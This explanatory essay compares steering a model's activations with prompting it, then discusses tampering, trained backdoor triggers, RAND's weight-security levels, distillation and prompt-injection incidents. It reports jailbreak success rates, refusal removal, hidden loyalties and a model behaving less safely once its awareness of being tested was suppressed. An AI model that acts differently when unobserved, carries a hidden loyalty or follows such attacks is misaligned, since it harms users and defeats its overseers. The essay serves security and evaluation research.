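Researchers usually calculate v the way Ball and colleagues calculated the refusal direction, by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives v = (2, −1). With λ = −1, adding λv changes a harmful request's activations from (4, 0) to (2, 1), which is closer to the harmless average.

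In one example, the small open model Llama-3.2-1B declined to write a program for breaking into a secure network, but started writing one when Mishra and colleagues steered it away from refusal. A vector for an "evil" personality changed its career advice from setting clear goals to sabotaging people who get in the way.

### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

A model with a limited vocabulary and context length can receive only a finite number of prompts. Even with no limit on length, the set of prompts is countable, meaning that they could in principle be listed one by one. Prompts can therefore reach only a countable set of points in the continuous space of possible activations. Steering moves the model away from one of these points, and a prompt could reproduce the new state only if that state were exactly another point in the set.

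Mishra and colleagues prove that such a coincidence has probability zero. For any two prompts, they define the squared distance between a steered state and an ordinary one:

g(Θ) = ‖r′ₖ − r̃ᵢ‖²

Here r′ₖ is the ordinary activation that the other prompt produces at position k, so the states match only if g is zero. For common types of network, g is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero with probability zero when the weights are drawn at random. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which g isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. The probability that any of a countable number of prompts gives a match is also zero, because it is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. An earlier proof extends this kind of result from random starting weights to trained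 models.

The result covers random vectors and vectors calculated from the model's own activations. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

However, the theorem excludes only exact matches. A steering vector a billion times weaker than usual, too weak to change a word of the reply, would also produce a state that no prompt can match exactly. The distance between steered states and those that prompts can reach matters more in practice, but Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. The theorem also assumes unlimited numerical precision, but computers round activations to a fixed number of bits.

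### Searching for a matching prompt

The experiments on matching states used three open models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Mishra and colleagues first tried to work backwards from activations to a prompt with an algorithm called SipIt. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activations match, and moves on to the next position.

SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When the researchers took the closest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. A version of Llama with activations and weights stored in fewer bits gave similar results, so rounding didn't create matches in that version.

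SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried many-shot jailbreaking, with up to 64 examples. Llama-3.2-1B started to refuse less often at 32 to 64 examples, while its activations moved further from the steered ones. The examples and the steering vector seem to weaken refusals in different ways. On the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

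This evidence is weak. The experiment used only ten test requests, and any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. One published reply, to the request for a hacking program, offered "a social media program to promote a secure network", which would count as a success even though it wouldn't help a hacker.

### A model that resisted one attack and not the other

Mishra and colleagues compared success rates on 572 harmful requests, using a very simple attack that makes the model's reply begin with "Here", as in "Here is an example". They tested seven models, including a version of Llama-3-8B that had gone through latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely even when an opponent disturbs its activations.

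| Replies that counted as compliant | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, hardened | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The hardened Llama is the best evidence for treating the two kinds of access separately. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure would have badly misjudged how the model responds to the "Here" attack.

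But a zero against a one-word attack doesn't show that the model resists prompts in general. The test didn't include optimised suffixes, thousands of repeated attempts or adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues. The "Here" attack also controls the start of the model's reply, which some services don't let customers write. The high scores with no attack also suggest that the phrase check passes many replies too easily.

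### Different states can produce the same output

Mishra and colleagues' theorem is about activations, so it does not establish their broader claim that no real prompt can bring out steered behaviour. A model turns its activations into a choice among perhaps 100,000 tokens, so a vast number of different activations lead to the same token.

In one experiment, the researchers put a steered reply in the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model reproduced the reply word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. The researchers point out that an attacker gains nothing from having a model repeat text the attacker already has, but this one example is enough to show that prompts can produce the same output as an internal state they can't reach.

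They had less success getting the steered reply without supplying it in the prompt. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve the result, produced one that quoted the reply's opening words and included an instruction not to refuse, but Llama-3.1-8B still refused. The searches were preliminary and aimed to reproduce a particular reply, whereas an attacker would usually accept any useful one.

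Steering a model past its refusals therefore does not prove that a prompt would do the same, but the theorem is not a reason to think that no prompt would. The same caution applies to developers' own tests. Mishra and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude 4.5 model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but steering that suppressed its awareness of being tested increased unsafe behaviour, to 8% in one trial. The increase could reveal what the model would do for a real user, or it could result from an internal state that no user would cause.

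### Steering is often less precise than a prompt

Access to the internals doesn't automatically give finer control over the words. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompts and steering at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the goals from broadest to narrowest were to give an enthusiastic reply, to use celebratory emphasis, and to include the word "hooray".

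The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it met the goal, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The table combines these three scores.

| Method | General goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Plain prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
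| Steering with a difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Steering with a specially trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering did as well as the prompt on general goals, but on exact wording the ordinary steering method did barely better than not intervening. That method makes the same change to the model's internals at every position, which can alter the tone of a whole reply but is poorly suited to producing a particular word at the right moment.

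Fort used activation attacks, optimised separately for each target, to force long sequences of exact tokens. White-box access can therefore give very precise control to an attacker who does more than add one general-purpose vector.

Whether steering outperforms prompting also depends on what is being controlled. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same kind of model. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Imitation requires facts about a person as well as a general manner, and naming the person in a prompt is an easy way to elicit those facts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) likewise reports that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompts.

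None of these comparisons used instructions the model was likely to refuse. Steering is most useful to an attacker when the model would refuse a prompt, as the hardened Llama did. An attacker with access to the weights can also use steering to suppress refusal and an ordinary prompt to specify the answer.

Steering can also imitate some effects of prompts. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that changing the internal representation of one token can reproduce what an extra prompt token adds to the output of an attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. The result assumes that the other internal states stay fixed, so it doesn't show that one edit can replace a whole prompt.

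### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training can't make a model safe against prompts unless it removes the bad behaviour completely. They treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt written in the style of P₋ is evidence that the bad component is the one producing the text, so the model gives that component more weight. If each sentence favours P₋ by an average of at least β on a logarithmic scale, then a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

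length = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) ÷ β

ε measures how closely the model's behaviour must approach the level that defines the bad component.

One example within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated has log 1/α = 24, β = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bad component starts with a weight of about one in 26 billion, but by the formula the attacker needs only (24 + 2.3 + 1.4) ÷ 10, or about three sentences. If training made the component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 0.7 of a sentence more.

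The formula also gives the amount of extra text an attacker needs to overcome some defences. If the system samples 100 replies and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another log 100 ÷ 10 sentences, or about half a sentence. If the system has a protective system prompt, the attacker must add text roughly in proportion to that prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so an attacker who starts with too weak a prompt has to write more later.

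Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on agreeableness in Llama-2-13B-chat. They couldn't extract a real bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. The original model's behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, close to the prediction, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

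The theorem's assumptions are stronger than the paper's summary implies. The model must have a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one, sentence after sentence. A small chance of behaving badly isn't enough. Occasional random slips might not form such a component, in which case a longer prompt wouldn't necessarily make them more common. The theorem also concerns average behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee that an attacker can get exact words or a correct answer to a technical question.

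Many-shot jailbreaking supports the general idea that a longer run of bad behaviour makes further bad behaviour more likely. But Claude 2.0 needed dozens or hundreds of examples, and its resistance fell along a power law instead of collapsing after a few sentences. Wolf and colleagues allow for a version of the theory in which β shrinks as the prompt grows, which would slow the shift towards bad behaviour.

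### Reachable in principle, hard to find

More broadly, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that GPT-style models can almost always produce any output if the attacker may choose any input vectors. This does not contradict Mishra and colleagues' theorem, because text can supply only the vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary.

The main idea is visible in a single block of the network, which computes

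g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Here x is the input, f is the block's calculation, and LN is a normalisation step that keeps the numbers passed to f within a fixed range. To get a chosen output y, the attacker needs an input that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). Because f's inputs are limited, its output is limited too. The right-hand side therefore maps a large enough ball of inputs into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one point in the ball unchanged, and any such point is an input that produces y.

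The theorem guarantees that an input exists but gives no practical way to find it. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for text, this search can be very hard. Deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length makes a given model produce a given answer is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind efficiently.

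NP-completeness gives defenders little assurance, because it describes the hardest cases and the proof uses models that Yu and colleagues constructed for the purpose. An attacker needs only one string that works on one real model, and searches such as GCG often find it.

### What prompts can't teach a model

Retraining can add abilities that a prompt can't. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, explain part of the reason through attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on the others. Adding a prefix to the input takes some attention away from the existing text, but in the first layer it can't change how the remainder is shared out:

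new attention = old attention × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

If a token places 60% of its attention on one word and 30% on another, and the prefix takes half of the total, those shares fall to 30% and 15%, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix also alters the inputs to later layers, so attention there can change, though in more limited ways than retraining allows.

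Petrov and colleagues tested prefixes made of freely chosen vectors in every layer of tiny models. These prefixes are more powerful than text, so their limits also apply to text prefixes. A model that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order reached 85% accuracy at sorting them in descending order after retraining, but 0% with a prefix.

Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. One model had learned four tasks and picked between them at random, and a prefix for one task made it perform that task 90% to 98% of the time. In a larger model, a prefix combined two known skills, sorting numbers and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But with a prefix, the same model reached only 1% on a new task that required counting how often each number appeared. After retraining, a similar model solved the counting task 92% of the time. The retraining adjusted no more parameters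 than a prefix that scored 0% on that task.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simpler example. If a model has learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, no prefix can adapt it perfectly to coins with only two possible biases. Retraining is more flexible because it can change how the model updates its predictions.

The counting limit on forcing exact words is stricter when one prompt must control the answers to many questions. There are far more ways to assign one-token answers to 20 questions than there are ten-token prompts, so most sets of answers have no ten-token prompt that produces them. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens as a prompt on LLaMA-7B and got 24,426 different continuations. When they used a single freely chosen input vector instead of a token, they found at least 46,812.

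Two theoretical results seem to suggest otherwise, but both depend on special weights. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a fixed transformer, the type of network behind language models, that can compute anything computable given the right prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, show that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere. They consider the weights their result requires highly unlikely to arise in a model trained on real data.

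The prefixes could also be extremely long. In the simplest case their bound covers, halving the error multiplies the length guaranteed to be enough by 2³⁷⁸, or about 10¹¹⁴. They note that a better proof might lower this factor.

The limit on new skills may matter less to attackers than these toy experiments suggest, because a large model has already learned a very wide range of skills that a prompt can combine. Petrov and colleagues conclude from successful jailbreaks that safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them. If so, attackers need to retrain a model mainly to add abilities it lacks or to remove its refusals permanently.

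### Retraining and tampering

Steering works only while the attacker's software keeps adding the vector. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so anyone who runs the altered copy gets the new behaviour from an ordinary prompt.

Altering a model no longer takes a large budget, and *TamperBench* (2026) points to two cheap methods. LoRA trains a small set of additional numbers instead of the whole model, and abliteration edits the weights to remove the refusal direction, which makes a steering attack permanent. Developers have proposed dozens of defences, and TamperBench provides a common set of attacks for testing them. It also measures whether the altered model is still capable, since removing refusals is of little use if the answers become worthless.

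In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) use "model tampering" to mean attacks that change a model's weights or activations. They tested models that had gone through safety training or training meant to erase dangerous knowledge. A few underlying factors explained much of how well the models resisted different attacks. The success of some tampering attacks also correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held out for checking.

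This qualifies Mishra and colleagues' conclusion. Even if steering a model doesn't prove that prompts can break it, some internal attacks can help predict which models are more vulnerable to prompts. A correlation across models can still have exceptions, like the hardened Llama, so evaluators need to test both kinds of access and report the results separately.

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an altered version could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web during reinforcement learning. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice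 systems.

The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

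This was a stronger test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because people who download a model can retrain it. But OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and the result depended on how capable gpt-oss was, not on any resistance to tampering. TamperBench notes that open models trail closed ones by only several months, and that leading developers have warned that their closed models may be crossing dangerous thresholds. The same test on a newer open model could therefore give a much worse result.

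An attacker who can retrain the model can also install a hidden trigger, by training the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the input and then to follow a harmful rule. The attacker chooses both the phrase and its effect, whereas someone who can only send text has to search for a string that already has the desired effect. The poisoned examples of Zhao and colleagues also created a trigger, without changing the weights, but it worked only while the examples stayed in the prompt. A trained trigger stays in every copy of the altered weights. To use it against a company's customers, the attacker has to alter the model that the company serves or persuade people to install the altered copy.

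## Weight security as the main barrier

An attacker who wants to plant a trigger in the model a company serves, or steal a copy of it, usually has to get into the company's systems first. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the best-known study of how to prevent the theft. It draws on published research and interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

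### Why RAND singled out the weights

Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing, data and research, and the weights are the result. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights skips that expense. They still need the model's architecture, the design of its network, and computers to run it on. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with $78 million could have GPT-4 write about 16 trillion tokens. (RAND converts its estimate to $0.0065 per word, which should be per thousand words.)

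Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees can do their jobs without copying the file. If a company limits a connection to one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

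A thief might not need the weights if they can learn how to produce similar ones. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research ideas, which a company can't secure as a single file. Some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each. Attackers in each class have all the abilities of those in lower classes, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

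| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights only on servers, hire outside reviewers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Let staff use the weights only through software that resists copying |
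| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the storage, limit outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Keep weights on a fully disconnected network, except those in production use |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. An intelligence agency might run a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

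RAND listed 38 ways to get closer to the weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked its experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They judged eight infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states. A company could therefore keep out every criminal group and still have no defence against some methods a government would use.

The levels summarise expert opinion, and RAND didn't test them on real systems. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some said the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND says SL5 isn't achievable yet and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level, designed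 for AI data centres that people still have to work in.

### How RAND treats attacks through the interface

RAND covers prompt attacks only when they could help someone obtain the weights or an equivalent. One way is to make a model run code. For example, MathGPT was an application that turned users' maths questions into Python programs. An attacker's question made the model write a program that exposed the application's environment variables, which are settings that often include secret keys. A thief could use this as a first step into a company's network.

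Another is model extraction, which works out the weights from the model's answers. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover the embedding matrices, which link tokens to the model's internal numbers, of several OpenAI models. These matrices are a small part of a model, but recovering them is an exception to the rule that someone who only sends prompts can't read the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about full extraction, with views ranging from very easy to obviously impossible.

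The attacker can also skip the original weights and train a new model on the target's answers, a method called distillation.

RAND leaves out prompt injections that don't run code, and training data poisoning. Its levels include some checks on what users send, such as blocking malicious queries and limiting how many queries each account can make. These checks are meant to protect the weights, though they might also catch some jailbreaks. A company could reach SL4 and still run a chatbot that gives out weapons advice, so a security level doesn't measure how well a model resists misuse.

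### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published in the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026, reported that security reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

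Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about the exact rating, because Level 3 depends heavily on things outsiders can't see, such as how many employees can reach the weights and how closely the company watches them. Reuters also couldn't verify the newspaper's report.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, describes protections aimed at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic conceded that these protections don't cover two kinds of attacker: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers). It said that no leading developer could stop them. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic may well fall slightly short of it, depending on how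 sophisticated an insider has to be before Anthropic excludes them.

Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The public version redacts its caveats about six of them without identifying which six. There are good reasons not to publish details that could help attackers, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to settle the dispute over the rating.

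RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry, so Faisal is too broad in describing its scale as a measure of protection against theft, tampering and exploitation. The December ratings are weak evidence about whether someone could alter either company's models unnoticed, although a state that can break in to copy a file might also be able to change one.

### Weight security next to limits on use

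Companies combine weight security with other safeguards. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists seven safeguards against the use of its models to make known chemical and biological weapons: weight security, real-time filters, monitoring after the fact, access controls, a bug bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing severe risks, has rules for publishing such reports and having outsiders review them.

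The framework's four threat models cover misalignment, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological risk, but not offensive hacking. According to ai.rud.is, however, hacking drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else.

Much can depend on limits on how a model is used. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with broad filters and offers Mythos 5 by invitation, with fewer filters, to organisations that help secure critical software. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without the restrictions placed on Fable 5's paying customers.

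### The case for putting weights first

The best argument for making weight security the priority is that the other safeguards depend on it. Filters, account bans and monitoring work because every request passes through the company's computers, so they stop working on a copy of the model that runs somewhere else.

Theft is also permanent. A company can patch a jailbreak in a model it hosts, but it can't recall stolen weights. RAND cites leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024 and calls the damage irreversible. It counts at least one of those models among the most capable of its time. Once copies are circulating, there is no reason to guard the original against theft.

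The developer would also be unable to monitor how people used a stolen copy of the model. With such a copy, GTG-1002 could have worked for years without Anthropic seeing any of its activity.

RAND says that some measures for the highest level of weight security may take years, because they involve rethinking data centres and restricting how employees work. A company can add a filter quickly when it discovers a problem, but if it waits until a model is clearly dangerous to start on hardware and staff vetting, the model will be poorly protected during its most valuable months.

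### The case against relying on weights

A company can secure its weights and still have an insecure model. Attackers have already got past refusals with ordinary accounts, and in July 2026 this cost tens of dollars on the least resistant flagship model. A jailbreak is narrower than theft, since it may work on only some requests and only until the company notices. Those limits matter for a long project, but they matter less if the attacker needs only one answer, because a patch can't take back that answer any more than it can take back stolen weights.

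People can also gain access to a restricted model through a supplier with weak security. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key for several Anthropic models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They never accessed the weights, so even perfect weight security would not have prevented this.

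Open models are a more basic problem because anyone can download and retrain them, and *TamperBench* put them only several months behind the best closed ones. If an open model can already do something harmful, securing a closed model's weights does very little to prevent that harm. A post on ai.rud.is gives the opinion, without citing tests, that the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5.

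Weight security can be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers by a few months. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release while partners used the restricted model to secure important software. A criminal who stole it in that period would have had the same tool before the repairs were finished. The benefit, however, is a temporary lead over everyone else. Each model's lead ends as open models catch up, so the company has to protect each new model in turn.

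Defenders also can't fully choose between guarding the weights and guarding the interface, because securing one gives attackers more reason to target the other. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. By the same reasoning, a spy agency that can't steal the weights has more reason to buy accounts, jailbreak the model or plant text where the model will read it.

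Finally, no leading developer claims to have the weight security against states that some threat models rely on. Level 3 is still worth the money, since it should keep out most criminals. But a government planning for theft by another government has to assume that the theft may succeed, and RAND's study explicitly excludes plans for limiting the harm afterward.

### Why a stolen copy doesn't control the original

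People sometimes talk as if whoever steals a model controls it. They control their copy. The text that a company's customers receive comes from

output ~ p_θ( · | C)

Here θ is the set of weights the company is running, C is the context, and ~ means the software draws the output according to the model's probabilities, p_θ.

Copying θ changes neither θ nor C. If the thief then retrains the copy, its weights become θ′ and people who use it get text from p_θ′, but the company's customers still get text from p_θ. To change what those customers receive, the attacker has to tamper with the company's weights or the software around the model, or put something into C, such as planted text.

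Theft can help with planted text, though, because attackers can develop the text on an exact copy of the target model. Strings built with the target's own gradients worked in all 50 of the hardest tests in *Claudini*, while those that Hofer and colleagues transferred to GPT-5 almost never did. Someone who stole a closed model could compute its gradients and test every attack in private. They would still have to guess the victim's system prompt, get the finished string to the victim's assistant, get past any filters they hadn't also stolen, and start again when the company replaced the model.

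Security measures that stop attackers from copying a model's weights don't always stop them from tampering with the model. A cap on outgoing data helps prevent theft because the weights are so large, but a saboteur may need to bring in only a small file or change a few lines of the code that prepares training data. Requiring two people to approve access could stop both theft and sabotage, provided the company applies the rule to changes as well as copies.

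### The least access each threat needs

How much weight security helps therefore depends on what the attacker wants. For each of five threats, the table lists the least access that could be enough and what the attacker would gain by also stealing the weights.

| Threat | Least access needed | What stolen weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Getting forbidden information | Sending prompts | No filters, bans or patches |
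| Large-scale hacking | Sending prompts through several accounts | No monitoring, and freedom to retrain |
| Hijacking a victim's agent | Planting text the agent will read | A private copy for developing attacks |
| Copying a model's abilities | Sending prompts in bulk | The exact model instead of an imitation |
| Hidden loyalties in a model others use | Changing the weights or what the model learns from | Knowledge of the model, but no control over it |

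#### Forbidden information

A person who wants a forbidden answer can try to jailbreak a hosted model or download an open one. Sometimes they don't need a jailbreak. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on chats by outside contractors who rated the models' answers (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). About 50,000 people had this access, and only their employers had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

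Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse. It also argues that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges. That argument is weak for this group, whose members averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, although most of those were presumably routine work. Only the filters were missing, so the models could still refuse. But for 11 months, working for a contractor let people bypass one of Anthropic's main safeguards, regardless of how well the company guarded its weights.

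#### Large-scale hacking

GTG-1002 ran its campaign through ordinary accounts, and later groups used stolen API keys. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the greater danger so far is that AI lets attackers work faster at every stage of a break-in and against more targets, with fewer people, rather than that it finds new software flaws in bulk. A hosted model gives attackers this advantage for as long as their accounts last.

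Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because a campaign split into harmless-looking requests shows up only when someone reads the requests together. Anthropic says it caught several attacks on its customers this way. Customers it had promised to keep no data from may object, and ai.rud.is raises the question of whether heavily regulated ones will leave.

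Stealing the weights would free the attacker from these constraints, but the attacker would then have to pay for the hardware to run a very large model. A state can do this easily, while a criminal may find this harder than replacing a closed account. For this threat, weight security therefore matters most against states, which it is currently least able to stop.

#### Hijacking a victim's agent

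To take over someone else's assistant, an attacker needs to get it to read text they supply, and sending an email can be enough. Stealing the weights isn't necessary, and it isn't sufficient either, because the attacker would still have to get the text to the assistant.

In its August report, Anthropic considers one version of this threat, in which an outsider hijacks an agent exempt from the usual filters and makes it do weapons research. Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get serious help this way, partly because criminals who could reliably hijack such agents would already be doing so on a large scale to get free computing for ordinary work. Nobody has found a significant operation of that kind.

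The argument is clever but limited. One criminal in Anthropic's own September cases used a prompt injection to make a vendor's system reveal its API keys and so gained free access, but a single case falls well short of an industry. More importantly, the argument concerns attackers who want to use the model. It doesn't apply to those who want the victim's files, which the flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed. Against those attackers, limits on what the agent may do are a much better defence than anything that protects the weights.

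#### Copying abilities by distillation

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned about mass copying of American models. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that since late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

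To avoid regional bans, the companies allegedly went through cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switched to another route when one stopped working. They also collected the models' written reasoning, so that a new model could learn from worked steps as well as final answers. MiniMax used prompt injections to try to make Claude Code respond as if it were a MiniMax product.

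Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on material it gathered between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later updates to V3 could have used the newer models, but the original R1 couldn't have, because DeepSeek released it in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI makes freely available. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

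Weight security does almost nothing to stop distillation. A billion tokens carry only about two gigabytes of information, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model's weights, and they leave as answers to paying customers. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately run at maximum capacity, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Under the last measure, an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why.

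To reveal less, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. On Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the main model writes between uses of its tools. To test this, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. These models gained clearly less in coding and hacking than they otherwise would have, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

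A distilled model may lack abilities that the copied answers didn't show, while a thief with the weights gets them all. But distillation also weakens the case for weight security indirectly. If the copier releases the new model openly, everyone gains access to some of the original's abilities, and attackers gain a surrogate that resembles the closed model.

#### Hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty secretly favours some person, company or government while appearing to work normally for everyone else. It might write code with a flaw that only one intelligence agency knows about, or give slightly worse advice to a rival's employees. Prompts alone can't do this to a model that millions of people share, because planted text can bias an assistant only in sessions where that text is part of the input.

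The attacker has to change the weights or influence what the model is trained on. Someone who steals the weights could only build a disloyal copy and try to get people to adopt it, perhaps by offering it as a free download.

Influencing what a model learns may require less access than stealing its weights. RAND's list of weak points in the AI supply chain includes chips, software libraries and data annotations (the labels and ratings that people supply for training). In one case, attackers slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, software that many AI developers use, and took data from the infected machines. RAND includes such attacks because they can lead to stolen weights, but someone in the same position might be able to interfere with training instead. The 50,000 contractors who rated Anthropic's models also had a small influence on what those models learned. It is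 unclear whether a few of them, working together, could have planted anything that survived the rest of training.

Someone with authority over training wouldn't need to break in, because the company has already given them access. An executive could order a hidden loyalty, or an engineer could add one to an approved training run.

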